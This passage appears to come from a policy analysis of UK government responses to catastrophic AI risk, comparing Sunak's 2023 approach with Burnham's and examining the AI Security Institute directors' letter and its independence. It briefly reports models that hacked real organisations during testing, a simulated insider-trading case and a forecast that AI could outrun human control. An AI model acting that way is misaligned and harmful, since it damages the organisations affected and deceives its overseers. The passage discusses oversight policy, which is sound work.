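| Company involvement | Chief executives met Sunak and signed the extinction statement | Companies supplied models and figures; two leaders spoke to Burnham the day before the letter's date |
| Policy asked for | Proposals ranged from a pause in training to a state laboratory | The Institute sought better evidence and agreed technical practices, not legal mandates |
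| Policy obtained | Safety work at the Taskforce, a summit, the Institute and voluntary testing; no pause | A Cabinet committee and a diplomatic plan; no new law by 5 December |

The evidence about how models behave is much better than it was in 2023. At Bletchley the Taskforce had to rely on a simulated case of insider trading, while Burnham's advisers could point to models that had hacked real organisations during testing. As the directors acknowledged, it is still a forecast that AI will outrun human control. Ministers also had less to set up this time because the Institute already existed. Burnham credited Sunak with founding it and called it "a global asset".

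De Zoete advised Sunak in No 10 in 2023 and led the work on creating the body he now runs. His return shows that concern about catastrophic risk has outlasted two changes of Prime Minister and a change of governing party. He also knows what a Prime Minister needs to act, which may help explain why the letter was short and easy for Burnham to quote.

The same continuity makes the letter weaker as independent confirmation of the earlier warnings. A man who helped build an institution because of a danger has reason to believe that the danger is real. His co-author and the Institute's testers provide some check, but they work for him. Outside scientists who can repeat the tests and MPs who can question the directors would provide better checks. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that the Institute had taken almost two months to confirm its request for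 a meeting. The Institute gave evidence five weeks later.
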